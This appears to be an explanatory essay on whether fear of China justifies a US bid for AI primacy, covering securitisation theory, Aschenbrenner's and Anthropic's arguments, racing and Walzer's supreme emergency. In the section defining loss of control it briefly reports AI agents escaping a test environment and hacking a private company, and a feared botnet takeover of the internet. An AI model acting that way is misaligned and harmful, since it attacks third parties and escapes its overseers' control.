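# Does an Existential Threat from a Rival State Justify a Bid for AI Primacy? The Argument and the Case Against Securitising AI

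## What securitisation, existential threat and primacy mean

Support has grown in the United States during the 2020s for the argument that a country must lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) because a rival state would otherwise threaten its survival. The rival is almost always China. Politicians, company heads and analysts use the argument to defend faster development and lighter regulation, and some want a lead that no other state could close. Critics reply that these people overstate the danger from China, that a race makes both war and uncontrollable AI more likely, and that talk of national survival damages the cooperation on which safety depends. Many critics draw on securitisation theory, which international relations scholars use to study how an issue comes to count as a matter of survival.

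An exchange in September 2026 illustrates most of the theory. A group of Democratic lawmakers asked Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, to delay a recess so that Congress could pass AI safeguards. Johnson answered that if Congress rushed regulations into law, the United States would "lose the race to China, and that is a threat to every single American", CBS News reported in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

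### How an issue becomes a security issue

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, members of what scholars call the Copenhagen School, set out the standard version of the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A securitising actor, here Johnson, presents a development as a threat to the survival of a referent object, meaning the thing he wants people to defend. Johnson's referent object was "every single American" and the threat was defeat in a race. An audience then accepts or refuses the claim. If it accepts, the actor can take extraordinary measures, steps that normal rules would forbid or delay. Securitisation is the whole sequence, and until the audience agrees there is only a securitising move. In Stritzel's summary of the scheme, in *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (2007), the actor can only propose a view of the threat, and the audience decides whether it becomes the common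 one.

On that test, Johnson had made a securitising move but had done little more. He asked Congress to hold off on legislation, not to grant emergency powers. That is a weak extraordinary measure and arguably not one at all, since legislatures routinely decline to pass bills. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, asked for far more in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Johnson's audience was also undecided. In the same days, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026), President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and pointed to the race with China, while John Thune, the Republican majority leader in the Senate, was working with Democrats on a bill against AI's most catastrophic risks. Thune's bill is hard to reconcile with full acceptance of Johnson's claim.

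Stritzel quotes three conditions from the 1998 book that make a securitising move more likely to succeed. The speaker has to follow the grammar of security, which is talk of survival and urgency. The speaker also needs authority in the eyes of the audience, and the alleged threat needs features that make the claim easy to believe. A Speaker of the House has authority by office, and China has the right features, probably more so than an AI accident. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), argued that security has conventionally concerned one will trying to override another. This was one reason he doubted that pollution counted as a security issue, since mostly nobody intends it. An AI system that fails through a design error also has no intentions, or at least none like a rival government's, so a politician who wants to raise an alarm about AI will find that the conventional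 language of security already fits China.

Wæver drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences do something instead of describing something, as when a person makes a promise by saying "I promise". Wæver treated "security" as a word of this kind. An official who says it claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to block the development in question. Wæver quoted Thomas Hobbes for the principle behind that right: whoever has the right to the end, which is peace and defence, has the right to the means, and is also the judge of which means are needed. An issue therefore becomes a security issue when power holders declare it one and, in the later version of the theory, win agreement, and no issue is one by nature.

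A realist, who explains world politics by the power and fears of states, will object that a missile is dangerous whatever anyone calls it. The objection applies to some of Wæver's wording. He wrote in 1995 that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so", and if taken literally, this means elites can never be mistaken about a threat. But he accepted that military threats exist whatever anyone says about them, and observed in the same chapter that a state needs adequate military strength if a foreign army crosses its border. The more careful reading goes back to Austin. Just as an insincere promise is still a promise, a false securitising claim can still succeed. The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* opens with such a case, George W. Bush's success in persuading most Americans that Saddam Hussein held usable weapons of mass destruction. A securitising claim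 can also fail when the danger is real, if no audience accepts it.

Securitisation theory can help establish whether Johnson's listeners came to treat China as a threat to American survival, but not whether China is one. Calling his sentence a securitising move therefore does not refute it. It is easy to treat the label as a refutation because Wæver himself wanted "less security, more politics", partly on the ground that those in power can use the word "security" to gain control of an issue for their own ends. That is a reason to be wary of their incentives, but they may still be right in a given case.

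A weakness that matters more in practice is that nobody has settled what counts as acceptance. *‘Securitization’ revisited* collects the criticisms. The 1998 book requires only that a claim gain "enough resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate. One later scholar proposed a change of policy as the sign of success, but policies change by degrees. There can also be more than one audience. When Tony Blair took Britain into Iraq in 2003, he failed to persuade the public but won the vote in Parliament, which gave him a formal mandate without moral support. Stritzel adds that it is unclear who the audience is when the securitising actor is a dictator, a problem that bears directly on a contest with China. The theory is useful for identifying what to look for in a speech, but much less useful for judging when securitisation has happened.

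### The nation or humanity

Johnson's referent object, the thing to be defended, was a nation, which makes this a case of national securitisation. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) introduced macrosecuritisation, in which the referent object is larger than a state. In the AI debate, that object is humanity. Senator Bernie Sanders made this kind of appeal in the same month as Johnson. "With the future of humanity at stake", he said, Trump should negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*.

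A speaker can name AI itself as the danger without speaking for humanity. According to the Los Angeles Times, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton urged Democrats to treat the threats posed by AI as an acute national security crisis. The threat they named was close to Sanders's, but their referent object was closer to Johnson's. The textbook chapter *Securitisation Theory*, from E-International Relations, recommends asking of any such claim whom the security is for, what it is from and who is to provide it. It helps to ask these questions separately, because a speaker can change one answer without the listener noticing.

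According to Buzan and Wæver, the national version is likely to be more common because states can easily cast each other as threats and each has a public ready to listen. Humanity has no parliament or army, so a speaker who appeals on its behalf struggles to find an audience that can act. The political scientist Nathan Sears later traced this difficulty through the nuclear age.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, looked for both kinds in American writing on AI. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, tagged passages with thirty codes, and counted which codes appeared together. Technical and scientific organisations tended to treat humanity as the referent object. Some government texts used a grammar of threat, with an adversary, urgency and a case for exceptional steps. Others, such as President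 Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, used a grammar of risk, in which harm is diffuse and the remedy is precaution and regulation.

Passages tagged "adversary" overlapped with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once, while passages tagged "risk" did so 27 and 66 times. "Risk" was a much more common tag (1,135 uses against 255), but the contrast remains after adjusting for that. About 7% of "adversary" passages overlapped with militarisation and under half a percent with regulation, compared with roughly 2% and 6% of "risk" passages. The sample is small and the researchers picked it themselves, so the percentages should not be taken as a measure of American opinion. They do fit the theory, which predicts that ordinary rule-making tends to drop out once a text mentions a rival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also recommend the risk grammar as the better basis for policy, but word counts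 cannot show whether it is.

Desecuritisation means moving an issue from emergency treatment back to ordinary politics and regulation. Wæver's main example was détente, the easing of relations between the Western and Soviet blocs in Europe. Communist governments treated nearly all contact with Western society as a threat to their existence, which gave them a pretext for repression. West German leaders tried to remove that pretext by accepting the existing borders and regimes for the time being, so that trade, travel and human rights could be negotiated. Wæver called this turning threats into challenges, a phrase he borrowed from Egbert Jahn. He thought détente probably helped create the conditions for the revolutions of 1989, but he did not claim that it caused them. Desecuritising AI would mean handling it through product law, licensing and trade negotiation, without appeals to survival.

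### What "existential threat" can mean

The phrase has at least three senses in this debate, and speakers pass from one to another inside a sentence.

In the plainest sense, an existential threat is one that could cause the **extinction of a population**, whether of one nation or of the whole world. The former Anthropic researcher whose warning went viral in September 2026 used this sense when he warned of an extinction-level event from AI.

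**The end of a state or its political system** is the sense closest to Wæver's theory. His test is whether a challenge decides if the state "is to be or not to be" as a sovereign unit. Conquest meets this test, and so does coercion so complete that a government can no longer refuse another state's demands. People may survive the end of their state or regime, as Eastern Europeans did when their communist regimes ended in 1989. Many of them welcomed the change, which shows that the survival of a regime is different from the good of its people.

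**Loss of standing** means that a country still governs itself but another country is richer, stronger or more advanced. Lucy Quaggin of the South China Morning Post reported in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (2026) that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks were concerned about China eroding America's lead. A shrinking lead, taken alone, is only a loss of standing. Most countries have survived for decades despite a large American lead in technology.

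Johnson's "threat to every single American" is compatible with all of these. Senator Ted Cruz was more vivid but no clearer that same month. If there were going to be killer robots, he said, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots", as quoted by CBS News. That preference makes sense if the danger is conquest, because then it matters who commands the robots. If the danger is that nobody commands them, it doesn't help that they are American.

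Loss of standing can lead to the end of a state. Wæver allowed that economic or political pressure would count as a security problem if it could overturn a political order as an invading army can. But anyone who argues this way needs to explain how falling behind would leave a state unable to refuse a rival's demands.

### Keeping pace, holding a lead, and primacy

"Winning" is also vague. A state might aim to keep pace, so that no rival gets far enough ahead to dictate to it. It might aim to hold a lead. Or it might aim for primacy, a lead large enough to set the terms on which every rival lives.

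A little notation shows how the aims relate. Suppose, crudely, that one number measures each state's strength in AI, A for one country and B for its rival, and let d be the smallest gap at which the stronger side can dictate terms. Then

- keeping pace requires A > B − d;
- holding a lead requires A > B;
- primacy requires A ≥ B + d.

Both states can keep pace at once if the gap between them stays below d. Only one can lead, but the other may still be safe. If one achieves primacy, the other has necessarily failed to keep pace. Each government therefore has reason to fear a rival's bid for primacy, even if the rival calls it defence. This is the root of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to be safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

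The dispute depends mostly on the size of d, the lead a country needs to dominate its rival. If d is large, a country that fears domination can protect itself by staying roughly level, and the fear gives it no reason to seek primacy. If d is tiny, the three aims become indistinguishable, because any lead is enough to dominate and being slightly behind is as bad as being far behind. Real cases are more complicated, since strength in AI cannot be reduced to one number, and a country with nuclear weapons may be able to refuse demands across a gap that would overwhelm a country without them.

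People seldom specify in public statements which aim they have. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way", which is holding a lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wanted to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" to leave breathing room to slow down. His stated purpose is modest, but his wording sets no upper limit, and a lead that keeps growing becomes primacy at some point. In September 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce was already describing American policy as a pursuit of primacy, which it called "technological hegemony".

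### The AI terms

Whether a small lead could be decisive depends on how capable the leader's AI would be. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Journalists often use a lower standard. *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (Common Dreams, 2026), for example, compares AGI with "a typical human". A race to that standard would end sooner and bring the winner less. Racing here means developing AI mainly to reach AGI or superintelligence before a rival.

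Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Sanders adds that it would operate "beyond our control". This prediction may turn out to be true, but including it in the definition assumes the answer to one of the main questions in dispute, since those who favour racing generally expect to control what they build.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. People in both the United States and China have raised it, and Xi warned of a "loss of control" of the technology in June 2026. An AI system can misbehave without humans losing control of it. In July 2026 OpenAI found that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment and hacked a private company. Such an escape is not loss of control as long as people can still shut the system down. Amodei feared something that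 would come much closer. The Los Angeles Times quoted him as saying that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

A decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. It is the most extreme form of primacy. A state that held one could end the independence of every other state, which is how falling behind in AI could threaten a country's existence. But a government that lost control of its own AI systems while pursuing this advantage would have no advantage to use, and its citizens would face the same danger as everyone else.

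## The argument that a rival's threat justifies AI primacy

If AI could give one state the power to dominate every other, coming second would put a country's survival at risk, and its government could reasonably treat the lead as a matter of self-defence. Written out in full, the case for primacy goes like this:

1. Very capable AI, at the level of AGI or beyond, is coming soon.
2. Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
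3. If a rival state gained that advantage, it would end the nation's freedom or its existence.
4. The rival is racing to build such AI, or will.
5. No safer course would protect the nation well enough.
6. Therefore the nation may seek primacy in AI, and perhaps must.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing, but sets out premises 1 to 4 much as they appear here to test the best case for it. Premise 5 is an addition, and the argument fails without it. Premises 1 to 4 show only that a rival's victory would be terrible and that the rival is trying for it. A government that accepted all four might still do better by negotiating a treaty, threatening to sabotage the rival's project, or guarding its own laboratories more closely.

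Premise 5 is really a comparison. Racing brings dangers of its own, mainly war and loss of control, so it has to remove more danger than it adds. Let r be the amount by which racing lowers the probability that the rival dominates, and V how bad that would be. Let c be the amount by which racing raises the probability of a catastrophe, and C how bad the catastrophe would be. Racing is the better course only if

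r × V > c × C.

Suppose, with invented figures, that domination and catastrophe are equally bad, and that racing cuts the rival's chance of dominating from 30% to 20%. Racing is then worth it if it raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10%, but not if it raises it to 20%. People who favour racing tend to dwell on how bad domination would be. Even if it would be enormously bad, racing may not be justified, because a catastrophe could kill the people of both countries and so may be even worse.

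### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fullest version of the argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He argues mostly for premise 2, the decisive advantage, and his main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. He estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks.

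Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could open a gap of that size quickly. Billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human, might make a century of military progress in under a decade. A lead of one to three years in AI would then mean a lead of decades in weapons. Robot factories would also produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, which is the obvious weakness of the comparison. Aschenbrenner replies that the advantage would probably hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and missile defences could stop whatever was left. This is conjecture, since nobody has built such systems, and other analysts expect cheap countermeasures to defeat them. But the argument depends heavily on this conjecture, because if China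 or the United States could still destroy the other's cities after losing the race, the winner could not easily dictate terms.

He also thinks a lead of only months could be enough, because of a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a small initial lead could grow rapidly once one side automates its research. This would make d, the smallest gap that allows one side to dominate, tiny at the moment the explosion starts, so keeping roughly level would give little protection.

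Aschenbrenner supports premise 4, that the rival will race, by arguing that China could "outbuild" the United States and steal its algorithms. China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and Huawei's best AI chip was only two to three times worse for its price than Nvidia's equivalent. He called it trivial for Chinese spies to infiltrate American AI companies. But he was writing in 2024 about what China could do "if and when" its leaders recognised the importance of AGI. He expected them to start racing later, partly in response to American progress.

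He is more careful about premise 3 than his chapter title suggests. He argues that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, because robot police and soldiers would never join a revolt or a coup. Yet he writes that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) intends, and he allows that it might leave other countries alone. He thinks nobody should have to bet on that. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the threat a probability, which then has to be weighed against the probabilities of war and loss of control.

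Aschenbrenner's argument for premise 5, that nothing safer would work, is probably the strongest part. He calls an early treaty on AI safety "fanciful". Any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see its military value, and it could gain everything by secretly breaking the agreement. In the arms control of the 1980s, by contrast, each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could overturn the balance by cheating with a few more. Premise 2 therefore supports premise 5, because a treaty is harder to trust when cheating would bring a larger advantage. But the same advantage gives the losing side a reason to attack before it is too late. Aschenbrenner admits this, and writes that at least initially "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous".

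He does want a deal with China eventually. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and China would accept limits on its own AI in return. China's leaders would have to believe this promise when nobody could force the United States to keep it.

In the next chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and superintelligence by 2030. He describes extraordinary measures: the leading companies would merge more or less "voluntarily", Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and researchers would accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", a forecast of what the government will do. That is hard to accept at face value, since the same chapter calls the project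 the only sane option. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that such a forecast is itself a securitising act which makes the dangerous world it describes more likely.

### Who else holds it

That November, the argument gained official backing from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on what trade with China means for national security. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain.

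*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) supports a similar government project on different grounds. It says the CCP has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. If so, China would get whatever the companies built in a private race. This is a good argument for better security but a weaker one for going faster, because speeding up without fixing the leaks would only give spies more to steal.

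Dario Amodei made a version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), published between Aschenbrenner's essay and the Commission's report. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would hold "robust military superiority" as a stick and offer the benefits of AI as a carrot to countries that supported it. It would aim to make even its worst adversaries better off taking the deal than continuing to compete. Amodei asks only for "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)", but he also wants democracies to "set the terms" on which powerful AI enters the world. This is primacy as defined here, held by a coalition instead of one state.

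The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had been blunter in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and the United States and the West do not. Accepting this ranking nearly settles the argument, because if nothing AI could do is worse than a Chinese victory, then V is larger than C from the start, and almost any risk taken to prevent that victory will look acceptable. A reader who fears loss of control more would need a reason to accept the ranking.

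The clearest official demand for primacy is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In the preface, President Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The reasons in the plan's opening lines are much less dramatic than Aschenbrenner's. According to the plan, as quoted by Asia Times, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". A country that missed these rewards would lose standing, but it would still govern itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also spoke of prosperity and security when he called winning the race "non-negotiable" in the White House (2025) announcement.

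The White House's comparison of the AI contest to the space race does not support the argument that national survival is at stake. Americans reached the Moon in 1969, and the Soviet Union lasted another 22 years with its nuclear arsenal intact. If the AI contest is like the space race, the winner gets prestige and useful technology, and the loser survives.

People have continued to make the argument in 2026, usually in the milder form. In August, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote about the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Politicians were still talking about winning in September.

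Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the most detailed of these restatements. The company, which Amodei runs, thinks the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when it expects AI to transform the economy and the military balance. Its argument relies less on China's own strength than Aschenbrenner's did. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and argues that Chinese companies stay close through smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these policies, because it sells the American models they would protect.

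Anthropic also dislikes the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a definite end point, which is why nobody speaks of a "GDP race", and that only a decisive strategic advantage could provide one. Without it, the losing states could still resist the winner and might catch up. Giving up the idea of a finish line is a large concession, because a continuing contest can justify trying to stay ahead, as countries do in many industries, but not the risks a country might take if it had one chance to avoid permanent defeat. Anthropic's talk of a closing window and a locked-in lead suggests that it has not fully made this concession.

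### National interest and the good of the world

Two different claims can connect the rival's threat to the conclusion that a bid for AI primacy is justified. The first is that racing serves the nation's own interest, and the second is that the world would be better off if the nation, or democracies generally, won. Amodei makes both claims in a single sentence, saying that democracies need to set the terms both to keep authoritarian states from overpowering them and to stop those states from abusing people inside their own borders.

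These aims require different amounts of power. A coalition that wants to avoid being overpowered only has to be strong enough to refuse demands, and it may manage that by keeping pace with its rival. To stop another government from abusing its own citizens, it needs power over that government. A speaker who begins with self-defence and ends with spreading democracy has therefore moved from a modest aim to seeking primacy, perhaps without meaning to.

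The self-interested version is easier to defend because it doesn't require proof that one side is morally better. For the same reason, any state can use it. A Chinese official could cite the plan for military superiority over China in Amodei's essay as evidence for premise 3 with the countries swapped. If the argument is sound for Washington, it may well be sound for Beijing too, and when either side accepts it, the other has more reason to be afraid.

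The moral version is not symmetrical in this way, but it requires evidence that democracies would use such power better. In a thoughtful defence, Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and a free society can notice and correct its mistakes. But a state with a decisive advantage has no equal left to correct it. He concedes that anyone with superintelligence would find the temptation to use its power "terrible", and hopes that America's constitutional checks would hold. The magazine Current Affairs was much harsher about Amodei's position, which it described as a story of Good Democracies against Bad Autocracies. Its writer pointed to the conduct of the current American government, which would command the technology.

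Anthropic makes a narrower moral argument that Chinese developers are less careful. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The gap is large, but it concerns misuse by customers and gives little indication of who would better control a superintelligence.

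### How far the means may go

These authors defend a range of strong measures with limits, some clearer than others. None of them claims that any means are justified, though critics sometimes describe the case for primacy that way. That claim would allow a country to do whatever improved its chances, including launching an unprovoked attack or suspending its own constitution.

Anthropic's list is the most limited, consisting of tighter export controls, action against distillation and promotion of American AI abroad. These are aggressive but ordinary trade and industrial policies. Amodei's entente goes further because it includes military superiority, but he also wants to win adversaries over with benefits. In a 2026 essay, he added that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like autocracies, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect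 themselves from their own AI*.

Aschenbrenner comes closest to the unlimited version. He wants the American economy on a "wartime footing" and a non-proliferation regime that the United States would enforce if necessary. He does not explain how it would enforce the regime against a nuclear-armed state. But he also proposes Senate confirmation for the project's leaders, an alliance whose members could check one another, and a promise not to use superintelligence offensively against countries that accept the deal. He uses "no holds barred" to describe the kind of race he wants to avoid.

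The Commission's recommendation and the Action Plan's race language set an aim and leave the limits to other law. Rubio's "non-negotiable" describes the goal, and it would be unfair to apply it to the means. But limits are hard to keep once people accept premises 3 and 5 in their strongest form. If defeat means the end of the nation and no milder measure will prevent it, an official who refuses a further step has to explain why refusing matters more than survival. Wæver found this logic in Hobbes, for whom a right to the end brings a right to the means.

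### Reasons to want speed or a lead

People who favour racing have further arguments that make its downsides look smaller. The simplest is that AI which works as intended would do a great deal of good, so people should have it sooner. It could speed up growth and cure diseases. Amodei guessed that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving, and on that view each year of delay would mean many more deaths. This would be a reason to build AI quickly even if China did not exist, but it is no reason to care who builds it first. It also counts against speed if building AI quickly makes it less likely to work as intended.

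A more technical argument concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their designers and users intend. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, safety researchers need advanced models because findings from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and because strong systems could do some of the research themselves. OpenAI once built its safety plan around an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. If alignment research can only advance with frontier models, slowing AI down would also slow safety research, and so would reduce risk less than it seems to.

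That is plausible, but it shows only that researchers need the models. If companies released the same models in the same order at half the pace, researchers would have twice as long to study each one. The argument supports racing only with a further claim, for example that the models do most of the safety work and do it almost at once.

Aschenbrenner makes a different argument, that a lead over rivals is a means to safety. Near superintelligence, he expects developers to face moments when they should pause, perhaps for six months, to check that they still control their systems. A six-month pause would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind, but a country with a 24-month lead would still be 18 months ahead. He therefore argues that a "healthy lead" of about two years could give developers time for safety work, while a close race would force everyone to rush. Anthropic gives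 a similar reason for wanting a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The arithmetic is right if the rival keeps its pace, but it doesn't distinguish America's lead over China from one American company's lead over another. A laboratory whose nearest domestic competitor is a month behind cannot safely use up the country's two-year lead. Aschenbrenner sees this problem and writes that Western laboratories would have to coordinate, which is one of his reasons for a single government project. Without some such arrangement, the country could have a large lead that nobody was in a position to use.

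A country that gets its lead by skipping tests and cutting safety research has already lost some of the safety it hoped to gain. It can avoid this by slowing its rival, through chip controls or better security against spies, without speeding up itself. The argument that a lead gives a country time to work on safety therefore supports those measures much better than it supports racing. The government would also have to be willing to pause when the time came, after its officials had heard for years that every month of lead was vital to national survival, and while a rival was catching up.

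### Which premise each objection must attack

The argument is close to valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion generally has to reject a premise. People who think AGI is decades away dispute premise 1. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose combined estimate gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, although many have since predicted a much earlier date. A long wait would leave more time to negotiate, and today's lead might be worth little by the end of it.

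There are two different objections to premise 2. Sceptics of the decisive advantage say that nuclear weapons, countermeasures or espionage would stop the leader from dominating anyone. Those who fear loss of control may accept that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful, but they deny that the first country to build it would control it, as premise 2 assumes. If they are right, the winner of the race will have built something that threatens the winner as much as it threatens the rival.

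Someone who thinks the United States would lose only wealth and influence if China led is denying premise 3. The objection in *Current Affairs*, that America cannot be trusted with such power either, weakens the claim that the world would be better off if America led. It does not challenge premise 3, and an American who cares only about America could ignore it. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark addresses that reader too, arguing that Amodei's strategy is against American security interests whatever one's ethics.

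Rendall and colleagues dispute premise 4 because they think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing might make sense against an opponent certain to race, but they deny that China is one and add that American conduct can affect what China does. This matters because they reconstruct the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, makes the related point that the argument can be self-fulfilling. If Chinese leaders believed American talk of permanent dominance, they would have good reason to start racing or to disrupt the supply of chips, perhaps by seizing Taiwan.

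Werner believes AI is too powerful to let a rival have the advantage, but she still objects to the argument. She wants cooperation that would give other countries access to frontier models on secure hardware. She mainly disputes premise 5, as does anyone who proposes a treaty or deterrence, or who thinks racing is more likely to bring war than to prevent defeat. These critics only need to show that their alternative is safer than racing, even if it still carries risks.

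A critic can also accept all five premises and deny that the conclusion follows. On this view, a threat to a nation's survival may permit a great deal, but not everything, and a government has no right to impose some risks on people in other countries.

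## Whether an existential threat can license any means

Suppose a rival really may soon build AI with which it could end the nation's freedom or existence. The government may then defend the nation, but it doesn't follow that it may use any means to do so. Philosophers of war have long argued about what a country may do to avoid destruction, and the best-known permissive answer concerns the British bombing of German cities.

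### Supreme emergency

Winston Churchill called Britain's position a "supreme emergency" in 1939, when he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway. The political theorist Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, thought Churchill was exaggerating but kept the phrase. He used it for a danger so grave that a government may override the normal moral limits on war, including the rule against deliberately killing civilians.

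For Walzer, the danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. He insists on the second condition because leaders tend to say their backs are to the wall whenever they are losing. Defeat can mean a minor loss of territory, an indemnity, the end of independence or the murder of millions, and he thinks only the worst of these could excuse killing the innocent. He set a similar bar in a later essay, "Emergency Ethics". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he wrote there that "anything less than communal death" is not enough. A loss of standing clearly falls short of that. Conquest is harder to judge, since Walzer has in mind whole peoples "enslaved or massacred", and many conquered peoples have suffered neither.

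Walzer's main case is Britain between the summer of 1940 and the summer of 1942. France had fallen and German armies were winning everywhere. Bomber Command was the only force that could hit Germany, but a 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that managed to attack their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. They could hit a city but not a particular factory. Walzer describes the decision to bomb cities as a wager of "this determinate crime" against "that immeasurable evil". The crime was certain, while nobody knew whether it would prevent a Nazi victory. He thinks Britain's leaders could make that wager if they had taken the best advice available and looked hard for alternatives, though he still calls the bombing a crime.

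The permission also lasted only as long as the emergency. In July 1942 Churchill himself observed that Soviet resistance and American entry into the war had opened other ways to win. The raids continued until 1945, and most of the roughly 300,000 Germans they killed died after the emergency had passed.

Many philosophers think even Walzer's exception is too permissive. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, finds Walzer's standard vague and defends a much stricter one, under which deliberately killing civilians is almost absolutely wrong. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends Walzer, partly on the ground that his exception is "tightly cabined". Lund seems right that it is narrow, since Walzer excuses one kind of act for about two years, in a war already under way against Nazi Germany. Anyone deriving a general permission from this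 exception would have to supply most of the argument.

### Whether a future loss in AI is imminent

Britain was losing the war in 1940, and Walzer writes that the more certain a German victory looked without bombing German cities, the more justifiable the bombing was. A country that is ahead therefore has the weakest claim to an emergency, and American leaders and companies mostly say the United States is ahead.

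Supporters of primacy have a good reply. Imminence matters because a country facing a distant danger has time to try something else. But if an intelligence explosion could make a small lead permanent within months, the last chance to prevent domination might come well before domination itself, while everything still looked calm.

Walzer accepts reasoning of this kind in his discussion of the Six Day War of 1967. He defends Israel's first strike although he thinks Egypt probably did not intend to attack at once. He argues that states may use force against a threat of war when waiting would "seriously risk their territorial integrity or political independence". But in this case Egypt's president had announced that if war came his goal would be Israel's destruction. Egypt's army stood on the border and could stay there indefinitely, while Israel could not keep its reservists in uniform for long.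 Walzer contrasts this situation with "a shift in the balance of power posing possible dangers at some future time".

A rival's progress in AI looks more like such a shift, at least while nobody has superintelligence and the rival has not threatened to conquer anyone with it. But if a government had strong evidence that its rival was months from superintelligence and planned to use it to disarm everyone else, it would be hard to deny that the danger was imminent. A general forecast that AGI will arrive within a few years is much weaker evidence of imminent danger.

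The measures may also outlast the danger. The atomic scientists who urged President Roosevelt to build a bomb feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. In November 1944 they learned that German scientists had made little progress. Walzer writes that this ended the scientists' own supreme emergency, but the programme continued. The United States used the bomb on Japan, which in his view had never posed the same kind of threat.

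Most of a bid for primacy, such as building data centres and restricting chip sales, doesn't involve killing anyone and needs no supreme emergency to justify it. Walzer's doctrine marks only the outer limit, and the ordinary tests of just war theory are more useful for everything short of it.

### Necessity, proportionality, last resort and success

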